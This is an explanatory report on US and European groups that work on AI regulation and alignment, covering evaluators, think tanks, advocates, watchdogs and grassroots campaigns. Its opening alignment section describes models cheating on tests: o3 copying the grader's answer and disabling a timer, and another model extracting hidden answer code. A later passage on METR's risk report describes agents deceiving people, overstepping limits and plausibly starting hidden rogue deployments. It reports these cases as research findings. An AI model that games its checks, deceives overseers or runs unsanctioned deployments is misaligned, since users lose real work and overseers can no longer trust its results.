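# Civil society and research groups working on AI regulation and alignment in Europe and the United States, and how they could be supported

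## What are these groups, and what do they mean by regulation and alignment?

Civil society groups are organisations outside government and business that act for a public cause. A growing number of them in Europe and the United States work on artificial intelligence (AI), including campaign groups, think tanks, university centres and small research laboratories. Some press lawmakers for rules on how companies may build and sell AI, others study alignment, and a fair number do both. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend.

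AI safety groups worry mainly about severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as a system that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. Digital-rights groups worry mainly about privacy, discrimination, surveillance and other ways AI affects people's rights now, such as when an employer uses software to rank job applicants or the police use it to identify people in a crowd.

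### Alignment

Developers train many AI systems by scoring each system's behavior and reinforcing whatever earns a high score. The score is a stand-in for what the developers want, and a system can sometimes raise it without doing what they intended.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clear case. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. METR's scoring software worked out the correct answer, ran o3's program, compared the two results and timed the run. The program searched the scoring software for the answer already worked out there and returned it without doing any real calculation. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. The program met the stated target perfectly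 but was useless to anyone who wanted a fast kernel.

Researchers call this reward hacking, and it predates chatbots. In a well-known earlier case, an AI playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled to collect points and never finished the race. That system had no concept of a race, but ignorance is a poor explanation for o3's behavior. When METR asked o3 whether the kernel plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". On a separate task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt presented that task as help for scientists, with real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR concedes that the model could probably tell the scenario was contrived.

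The importance of this is debatable. An early version of o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs across one broad set of tasks, but in every run of one particular task. METR itself called the behaviour fairly benign, because o3 openly described what it was doing and the resulting programs failed in obvious ways. METR was more worried about the likely remedy, because a developer who punishes the cheating it can detect may end up with a model that cheats undetected.

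Newer models have not followed a single trend. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its usual setup. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. By December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security startup, had measured how often 20 models cheated across 25 ordinary scenarios. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently reduce the measured rate a great deal, but it is harder to tell whether a model with a low rate is honest or just hides its cheating better, for the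 reason METR gave.

A system can be aligned in this sense even if its intended goals are bad. For example, a hiring system that screens out older applicants because the employer wants it to is aligned with its user. Digital-rights groups would still object to it and seek a legal remedy.

### Regulation

When these groups call for regulation they usually mean some mixture of five tools.

Disclosure rules require a company to publish or report something. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law whose duties take effect in stages, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the material they trained on. Testing rules require the company, a public body or an outside organisation to check a system before or after its release. Liability rules let people who suffer harm sue for compensation; the EU's 2024 directive on defective products, for example, covers software. Bans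 prohibit a use altogether, as the AI Act does with "social scoring", in which an authority or company grades people on their conduct and treats them worse for it in unrelated matters. Licensing rules, which governments already apply to medicines, require a company to get official permission before it sells a product or, in some proposals, before it builds one.

The tools differ in what they require of the state. Disclosure costs little, but someone has to read what companies publish and act on it. Liability needs no specialist regulator, but it applies only after harm has occurred and depends on a victim who can prove the cause. It is also a weak deterrent when the damage would exceed what the company could pay, which is the case AI safety groups have in mind. Licensing can stop a product before release, but only if officials are able to assess it, and the cost of applying weighs more on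 small firms than on large ones.

Regulation and alignment overlap in testing, because a legislature can require a test only if someone has devised one that works. When METR tried to measure Sol's performance on a suite of software tasks, it found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating. A law that set a threshold on such a score would have the same problem.

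### What the groups produce

Technical research groups produce papers, software and methods. Some work on interpretability, which involves examining a model's internal workings to find out what it is computing. Others work on control, developing safeguards meant to hold even if the model tries to get around them. Much of this work happens in university laboratories, and some at independent nonprofits such as Redwood Research in California.

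An evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and reports the results. The work depends on access. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, which gave the company under test a veto over the published findings. To its credit, METR discloses these terms at the top of the page.

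Policy analysts, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, write studies, answer government consultations and suggest wording for laws. Advocacy groups promote a position by meeting legislators, briefing journalists and buying advertisements. ControlAI, for example, campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. Litigators, such as the Austrian group noyb, bring court cases and formal complaints, often under data-protection or discrimination laws that predate modern AI. Grassroots groups such as PauseAI organise volunteers, protests and letters to elected representatives.

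Training organisations supply people to all the other groups. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, lists workshops, competitions, fellowships and online courses among its *Field Building Projects*. Short research fellowships under a senior mentor have become a common way into the field. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects offered by four such programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn.

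Few organisations do only one kind of work. The Center for AI Safety, for example, does both research and advocacy. A group's mix of work is a good indication of whom it can risk offending. A litigator can take legal action against a company that refuses to speak to it, whereas an evaluator that wants access to a model before release usually needs the developer's consent.

### Legal forms

In the United States, tax and election law determine much of what a group may do. Most research groups and think tanks are 501(c)(3) organisations, named after a section of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, but the groups may not support or oppose candidates for office and may do only a little lobbying. A group that opts for the fixed scale may use 20% of the first $500,000 it spends each year for lobbying, and a falling share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year.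 Lobbying here means only attempts to influence particular legislation, so a 501(c)(3) can publish a study of AI risk or comment on an agency's draft rule without using up its allowance.

A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit for its cause and may do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction. Many groups therefore pair a 501(c)(3) for research and education with a 501(c)(4) for lobbying.

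A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4) that keeps its own donors private. Both sides of the AI debate use super PACs. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes an industry-backed super PAC that started with more than $100 million and was meant to discourage AI regulation. In October 2026 it reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while super PACs on the AI safety side had become a major source of campaign money.

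Europe has no equivalent of this three-way split. Most groups there are nonprofit associations formed under one country's law, such as the German *eingetragener Verein* or the Belgian *association sans but lucratif*, and their freedom to campaign varies by country. A charity in England may campaign for a change in the law that serves its purpose but may not support a political party. In Germany, the highest tax court ruled in 2019 that the campaign network Attac was too political for charitable tax status, and the ruling made other German associations cautious.

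The EU Transparency Register is more important for anyone who wants to influence EU law. It is a public database of lobbyists, including companies and civil society groups. Lobbyists must be registered to meet a commissioner or senior official of the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. Companies declare roughly how much they spend on lobbying, while groups that represent no commercial interest declare their budget and main sources of funding.

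### Two lines of descent

Digital-rights groups are the older kind. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US group, started in 1990, and European Digital Rights, a network with its office in Brussels, started in 2002. They became known through disputes over encryption, telephone records and online tracking. They saw AI as a continuation of these issues because it was software that used personal data to make decisions about people. A turning point in the United States was a 2016 investigation by the newsroom ProPublica into a score that courts used to predict reoffending. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Consumer organisations came to AI through their work on unfair pricing and unsafe products. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, such groups already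 had lawyers and contacts in Brussels.

AI safety groups grew out of work on existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which was posted on a forum for the effective altruism movement, counts organisations starting with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. For more than a decade the field was a small circle of philosophers, mathematicians and programmers with little interest in legislation. More than 40 of the roughly 70 technical organisations in the count date from 2022 or later. METR, ControlAI and PauseAI all appear under 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest group, has one entry for technical research that ends in 2024 and another for advocacy that begins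 the same year, when it gave up on solving the problem itself and turned to asking governments to act.

Safety groups and rights groups now sometimes support the same proposals, and other kinds of organisation have joined them. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, is backed by safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, and by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on rights. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, none of which began as a technology group, also endorsed it.

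### How many people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE), a staff count that combines part-time posts into full-time ones. About 600 do technical work and 500 do non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 400 FTE for 2022, with 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

The author searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited each one's website and estimated how many staff worked on AI safety. If only part of an organisation worked on it, the author guessed the fraction.

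Most readers who commented on the post thought its total was too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out that the method counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations but misses academics who do the same work without the label. The researcher also put the centre's technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 in the post. Others named missing groups, including Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. But a commenter from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which the post listed at 25 full-time equivalent staff, thought perhaps only a quarter of its work belonged in the count.

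The field has probably grown less steeply than the jump from 400 to 1,100 staff suggests. Technical staff doubled in three years, or about 26% a year, which is close to the 21% in the author's own model. Non-technical staff rose from 100 to 500, or about 70% a year, but the model gives about 30% for that group. If they had reached 500 by growing 30% a year, there would have been about 230 of them in 2022, not 100. Either the earlier estimate missed many people or the later list used broader criteria.

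The total of 1,100 both overcounts and undercounts civil society. It includes about 110 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and about 135 at public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. Without them roughly 850 remain, some of whom work for startups or in China. But the count was meant to cover only work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most tasks. It includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, at 15 FTE each, but omits European Digital Rights, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, three of the best-known digital-rights groups working on AI. The total therefore doesn't show how many people press for rules on AI in general.

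In spring 2026 MATS, the largest of the research fellowships, paid for a fuller survey of the safety field, which tried to identify every AI safety organisation and find out its headcount and annual spending. Publication is planned for later that year. The survey has some of the same problems, since some people hold posts at three or four organisations and for many groups AI is only part of the work.

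## Which groups work in the United States, and what does each kind do?

American groups differ most in whom they try to persuade. Some write for engineers at AI companies, some for officials or legislators, and others for judges, journalists or voters. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) instead sorts people in AI politics by belief, into six camps including AI Safety, AI Ethics and AI Populists. Sorting by belief is better for understanding an election, but it puts a research laboratory in the same camp as a lobbying office, and a donor needs to know which of the two is short of money or staff.

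Groups in this field often change their names. METR was ARC Evals until late 2023, the youth-led lobbying group Encode was formerly Encode Justice, and Open Philanthropy, a major funder, is now Coefficient Giving. Some groups have nearly closed, including the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress and has stopped most of its work for lack of money. It has kept its 501(c)(4) status, a training network for young advocates and a free service that reviews draft bills.

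### Technical research and evaluation

METR studies what the most advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. An agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer by itself. METR names 25 technical staff on its website. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can finish about half the time. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled people to do it and recording how long they take. In March 2025 it reported that the time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months for six years.

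METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered whole companies instead of single models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how their staff used them. METR concluded that the agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It also found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks, though it knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

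METR has continued this kind of work, and its *Updates* lists a review of part of Anthropic's risk report in November 2026. Redwood Research, which did much to establish the study of AI control, advises governments and companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Redwood and METR have also jointly investigated an incident at OpenAI.

FAR.AI, which Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded in 2022, looks for weaknesses in AI systems that seem strong. Its best-known study suggests that a system can be superhuman on average and still fail badly against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. Researchers from FAR.AI and several universities trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far better than any human player. The attacker won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into a blunder, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

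FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to open a division that would help governments verify developers' safety claims, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). *FAR.AI Staff* reports that the European Commission's AI Office chose the group in February 2026 to lead research on whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. FAR.AI also runs conferences, and *From Discovery to Deployment* lists a New York legislator, an Anthropic researcher and a think-tank analyst among the speakers at one. Such a conference may be the easiest way for a legislator without technical staff to find someone who can interpret a safety report.

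The Center for AI Safety mostly supplies things that other researchers need. It was founded in 2022 and has 21 to 50 employees, according to 80,000 Hours' *Center for AI Safety*, an entry on a careers site. It offers a textbook, a three-month fellowship on AI's effects on society and a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety tests. It has also collected very hard questions from experts for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of how much AI systems know. Its most unusual offer for academics is free computing. Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* describes a cluster of 256 A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, but states that the centre is not taking new applications.

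The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, founded in 2016 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, publishes research and trains doctoral students. Its central idea is the assistance game, in which a machine has to help a person without being told the person's goal. The machine considers many possible goals and revises their probabilities as it watches what the person does. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their trying to do so is evidence that it has misunderstood what they want. For years researchers could solve these games only in very simple settings. In 2025 a CHAI team trained an assistant that helps a player build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told the design, and in a trial with human players it reduced the number of actions they needed. The idea is still a long way from practical use, because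 the goals of a company or a government are much harder to infer than the shape of a house.

### Policy research

Policy researchers turn technical findings into proposals that officials could adopt. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 and specialises in evidence that others lack the language skills or data to collect, for instance by translating Chinese policy documents. In 2025 its analysts reviewed almost 3,000 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military and found that many private companies and civilian universities had won contracts. CSET also makes grants and is one of FAR.AI's main funders.

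The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, founded in 2023, has studied ways to locate exported AI chips. In one method, trusted servers at known locations send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, and a chip smuggled to another continent cannot reply in time. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a location check on exported chips. The institute's research is a typical think tank contribution because it gives a legislator who already wants tighter export controls a way to enforce them.

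RAND, a research institute that has advised the US military since the 1940s, is far larger and older than either and treats AI as one subject among many. Its 2024 study on protecting AI models from theft described 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of defence, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. AI companies and other researchers now use the levels as a common scale.

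Much policy research is quick commentary on other people's proposals. OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. Sixteen days later, Khan (2026) examined it for the Institute for Security and Technology in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a large Washington think tank, compares state laws with the EU's and finds that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state's. It also notes that the strictest state proposals failed while more moderate ones became law.

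Not all policy research favours more regulation. The Foundation for American Innovation is broadly on the political right and wants technology to advance faster. It reports revenue of about $20 million in 2025, up from $5 million in 2024, and has more than 30 full-time employees and 27 outside fellows.

### Legislative advocacy

Advocates need to know how a legislature works at least as well as they know AI. A former Senate chief of staff is likely to know when a committee will change a bill and whom to call beforehand, which few alignment researchers would know. *Team* lists 36 people at Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's president, Brad Carson, is a former member of Congress who also speaks for the Public First network of super PACs, and other staff have worked for senators of both parties. Two came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that has since opposed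 one of the bills discussed below.

Americans for Responsible Innovation set up a programme for the states in September 2026, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026). Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative* gives its size as a dozen new staff for all 50 states. That is about one person for every four legislatures, so the group will have to choose where to work.

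Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15. In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill by proposing the idea or the wording and rallying support while a legislator takes it through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the sponsors of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. Sponsors also have to decide which changes to the bill they can accept. The committee later recorded that amendments had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and all three groups remained sponsors.

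Advocates spend much of their time on rebuttals. Encode's *The RAISE Act* responds to the complaint that a New York bill would burden startups. It points out that the bill covered only developers spending at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Legislators can use answers like this in a debate without understanding how models are trained.

Secure AI Project is smaller and focuses only on severe risks. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, used to be policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, testified to Illinois legislators in 2026 that the capabilities of models double every four months. The figure probably comes from METR, whose recent estimates are similar, but METR measures the length of certain tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete. A model that can complete a task twice as long is not twice as capable in general.

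The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has a broader audience. The institute's *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025) puts its staff at more than 35 in the United States and Europe and calls it the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. The claim to be the oldest is hard to reconcile with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's start in 2000. The Future of Life Institute lobbies, organises open letters and grades AI companies on safety, and no company scored better than C+ in its 2025 reports. Newspapers print these grades, although they leave out most of the detail in a technical assessment.

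Research groups sometimes lobby through a sister organisation, as the Center for AI Safety does through the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* supports, among other policies, federal investment in American chip factories, arguing that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off the chips US companies depend on.

### Rights and accountability groups

These organisations focus on people whom AI systems have harmed or might harm. Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971, and both the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy and Technology date from 1994. Many of these groups roughly belong to the AI Ethics camp, which Gage describes as having influence but no political spending.

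EPIC often uses existing law. In 2019 it filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, against HireVue, which sold software that scored job applicants partly on their facial movements in video interviews. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped the facial analysis. The commission had not ruled on the complaint, and HireVue said the facial data no longer added much to its predictions, so it is hard to tell how much the complaint contributed.

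The Center for Democracy and Technology combines legal analysis with surveys. In October 2025 it reported that about 85% of teachers and a similar share of students had used AI during the previous school year. Data and Society, a New York institute that the researcher danah boyd founded in 2014, employs social scientists who study how people experience automated systems at work and elsewhere. They look for problems that testing the model alone would often miss, such as a manager treating a software score as an order.

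The AI Now Institute began at New York University in 2017 and is now independent. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, treats the main problem as the concentration of money, data and computing in a few companies, so its remedies include competition law and labour organising as well as rules for AI systems. In June 2025 the institute joined the Consumer Federation of America in asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots that presented themselves as therapists.

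Public Citizen writes model laws, tracks state bills and pressures companies directly. In November 2025 it demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, an app that generates realistic video, because of the risk of fake footage of real people. The demand was easy for the public to understand and required no inside knowledge of the model.

### Watchdogs

A watchdog compares what a company promised with what it did. The Midas Project, founded by Tyler Johnston, does this for AI developers. This work matters more under SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a promise can now be illegal.

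In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". At that level, the framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages research, and the Midas Project saw no sign of them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

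Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, thought the documents were clear and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before release. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The accusation is unproven, but OpenAI's reply shows how much compliance depends on the wording of a document that the company itself writes. The Midas Project could raise the issue because both the framework and the model's safety report were public, but it could not check what OpenAI had done internally.

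### Grassroots groups

Organisations that recruit ordinary volunteers came late to AI safety. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field traditionally excluded the public by design, and that worries about jobs and other current issues may bring people in.

PauseAI US wants a global treaty that bans building AI smarter than humans until someone knows how to make it safe. It is legally separate from the international PauseAI network, which says the two have different leaders and approaches. PauseAI US describes itself as a small team. As a 501(c)(3), it can lobby only within legal limits. It says its organising director meets congressional staff in Washington, connects voters with their representatives, and runs online workshops where volunteers write to legislators about a particular vote. In *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, De Simone (2025)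 asked for volunteers who could give five to ten hours a week.

Humans in Control is newer and is focused on the 2028 presidential election. According to its announcement (Humans in Control, 2026), Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, took over as director on 10 August. It has a 501(c)(4) arm for work aimed at candidates. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. The group is concentrating on states that vote early in the primaries, where a few dozen persistent people at campaign events can make a candidate take a position.

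Its leaders admit they do not yet know whether volunteers will stay, or whether someone who joins over child safety or job losses will care about losing control of advanced AI. They also say that public pressure could not produce an international agreement without diplomats and a technical means of verification, which other groups would have to supply.

### One demand from paper to law

Demand for independent audits of frontier developers arose because evaluators depend on the consent of the companies they test, as METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

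Advocates had already asked for compulsory checks. Center for AI Policy's *Please Donate to CAIP* presents mandatory private audits as the centre of the group's model legislation. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* quoted an expert report commissioned by California's governor to support the view that transparency alone is insufficient. It also cited METR's work as evidence. In an earlier release from Encode, a founder of Secure AI Project had quoted the same report in favour of SB 53, because the report also supported transparency.

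But "audit" can mean many things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defines it as an outside body using deep and secure access to private information to check a developer's safety claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Stanford, the Institute for Law and AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, though not all contributors endorse every claim.

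The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and looks mainly at particular systems. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to move soon to the second level, where auditors see more private information and review the whole organisation. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that accredits auditors and can remove the accreditation of bad ones.

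The Illinois legislature took up audits that spring in SB 315. It is unclear whether the bill's drafters used the paper, but they soon faced one of the problems it raises. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then specified who could do an audit, what it should include and how to protect company secrets. They drew on requests from Secure AI Project, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and Anthropic, a company the law would cover.

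Industry groups still objected that there were no national standards for auditors. A coalition of startups complained about the cost, even though the bill covered only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The coalition's director argued that successful AI companies would soon exceed that threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law requires developers to have an annual audit by an independent third party, publish a safety framework and report on new models.

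How new Illinois's audit requirement was depends on whether New York's law already had one, and sources disagree. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, writes that New York's law kept a single audit, for when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that negotiators removed the audit rule altogether. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) supports the second account, calling Illinois the first state to mandate independent audits.

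The law requires less than the researchers asked for. An Illinois auditor has to check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. Wisor told Dougherty that a developer could keep all its promises and still release something risky, so as the next step, outsiders should judge the risk itself. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights adds that some frameworks are too vague to audit because companies write only that they "may" consult outside experts.

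The audits begin in 2028, which leaves work for nearly every kind of group. Researchers have to devise tests that auditors can trust, and policy analysts have to propose standards for the auditors. Watchdogs can compare the published frameworks with what companies do. OpenAI now wants audits in national law as well. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists independent audits among the essentials of a national standard but warns against further additions by the states. Advocates who want auditors to judge the risk itself will therefore have to argue with a company that was on their side in Illinois. Neither Schweikert's nor Dougherty's account mentions grassroots groups, and the bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House unanimously. A campaign with less industry support would probably need them more.

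| Kind | Examples | Main output | Whom it tries to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research and evaluation | METR, Redwood Research, FAR.AI, Center for AI Safety, CHAI | Tests, safety methods, risk assessments, trained researchers | Developers, other researchers, technical officials |
| Policy research | CSET, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, RAND | Studies, data, policy options | Officials and legislative staff |
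| Legislative advocacy | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, Secure AI Project, Future of Life Institute | Bill text, testimony, rebuttals, open letters | Legislators and governors |
| Rights and accountability | AI Now, EPIC, Center for Democracy and Technology, Data and Society, Public Citizen | Complaints, surveys, social research, model laws | Regulators, legislators, the public |
| Watchdogs | The Midas Project | Documented accusations of broken promises | Attorneys general, journalists |
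| Grassroots | PauseAI US, Humans in Control | Volunteers, letters, meetings, local events | Voters, candidates, elected representatives |

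## Which groups work in Europe, and what does each kind do?

The European Union already has a general law on AI, the AI Act, while American advocates are still trying to persuade Congress to pass one. Groups in the EU therefore mostly work on how officials interpret and enforce the Act, or try to stop politicians from weakening it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of its provisions began to apply. The Act does not bind the United Kingdom, whose government has relied mainly on existing regulators. Groups in London therefore tend to advise ministries and AI companies, though several also work on EU rules.

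### Digital-rights groups

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is the largest network of its kind in Europe, but its central office is small for what it covers. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 full members, from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, to Statewatch, which monitors police and border forces. In 2025 the Brussels office took in €2,467,057, spent €2,387,627 and ended the year with 19 full-time employees and one part-time. Seven of the 20 people on its staff list work on policy, covering AI, spyware, encryption, border surveillance, data protection, online platforms and digital identity.

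The office copes by sharing the work with members. Its AI core group has 20 active members and some close allies. When the European Commission asked for views on which AI systems should count as high-risk, EDRi and an allied coalition wrote a guide to answering the questions, which many partners used. The office also coordinated EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a critical analysis of the amendments, with large contributions from Access Now, Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch. Politiscope, a Croatian group, also signed it and could hardly have produced something so detailed alone. But an official who receives dozens of similar answers cannot easily tell how many organisations studied the question for themselves.

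EDRi counts the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's bans among its main results of 2025. It reports that the Commission adopted many of EDRi's recommendations in the guidelines and addressed its objection to a blanket exception for national security. But the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and a court could read the Act differently.

EDRi also makes small grants to members and partners, totalling more than €200,000 in 2025, up from €85,300 in 2024. In one round, six of 14 applicants won grants of €6,000 to €10,000, which they used for things like a staff retreat or basic running costs. Organisations this short of money will struggle to spare a lawyer for a new consultation.

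The members are independent and varied. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom was founded in 1999 and accepts no money from governments or Big Tech, according to its *Annual report 2025*. In Vienna, epicenter.works had 2,127 supporting members in 2025, according to its *Transparency Report 2025*. The Panoptykon Foundation, which started in Warsaw in 2009, is one of the best-known groups in central Europe. In 2025 it criticised Poland's draft rules for applying the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. EDRi says this criticism started a national debate about censorship, after which the government suspended and rewrote the draft.

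Access Now is much bigger than EDRi's office, but most of it is outside Europe. It started in California in 2009, campaigns worldwide against internet shutdowns and spyware, and runs a 24-hour helpline. Access Now's *Combined Financial Statements* (2026) show that it spent $15.8 million in 2024, including $1.46 million by its Belgian association. The American parent also rents space in Berlin, so the Belgian figure probably leaves out some European work. Even so, counting the whole budget as European would overstate Access Now's work there several times over.

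The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a foundation in The Hague with the equivalent of 18 full-time staff, came to AI through its work on freedom of assembly. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition on people who attended. According to its *Annual report 2025* (2026), ECNL worked with EDRi, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union on a legal analysis that concluded the law probably breached the AI Act's restrictions on identifying people in public in real time. More than 40 organisations then asked the Commission to investigate.

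The Budapest march went ahead with an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people, which EDRi calls a significant achievement. It is hard to know how much the legal analysis contributed to this. Observers saw facial recognition vans at the marches in Budapest and Pécs, the authorities opened criminal proceedings against the organisers, and a year later the law was still in place. ECNL claims only that it mobilised groups, drew attention to the possible breach and put pressure on the Commission. It now hopes Hungary's change of government in 2026 will lead to repeal.

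ECNL also works with those who build AI systems. It worked with the social media platform Discord and the city of Amsterdam to test its method for consulting affected people. Amsterdam was developing bicycles that scan public spaces with image-recognition software, and ECNL says residents' advice led to changes in the system.

AlgorithmWatch, which started in Berlin in 2016, tests AI systems and publishes journalism about them. Before three German state elections in 2024, it put 817 questions to models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and collected 598,717 answers. AlgorithmWatch's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) says that Microsoft's Copilot answered nearly all the group's questions about candidates until 28 August, when Microsoft changed it to block more than 80% of them. AlgorithmWatch writes that it forced Microsoft to make the change, but elsewhere in the report it attributes the change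 to better data sharing with the company. Most of the other models still made many of the errors AlgorithmWatch had found a year earlier.

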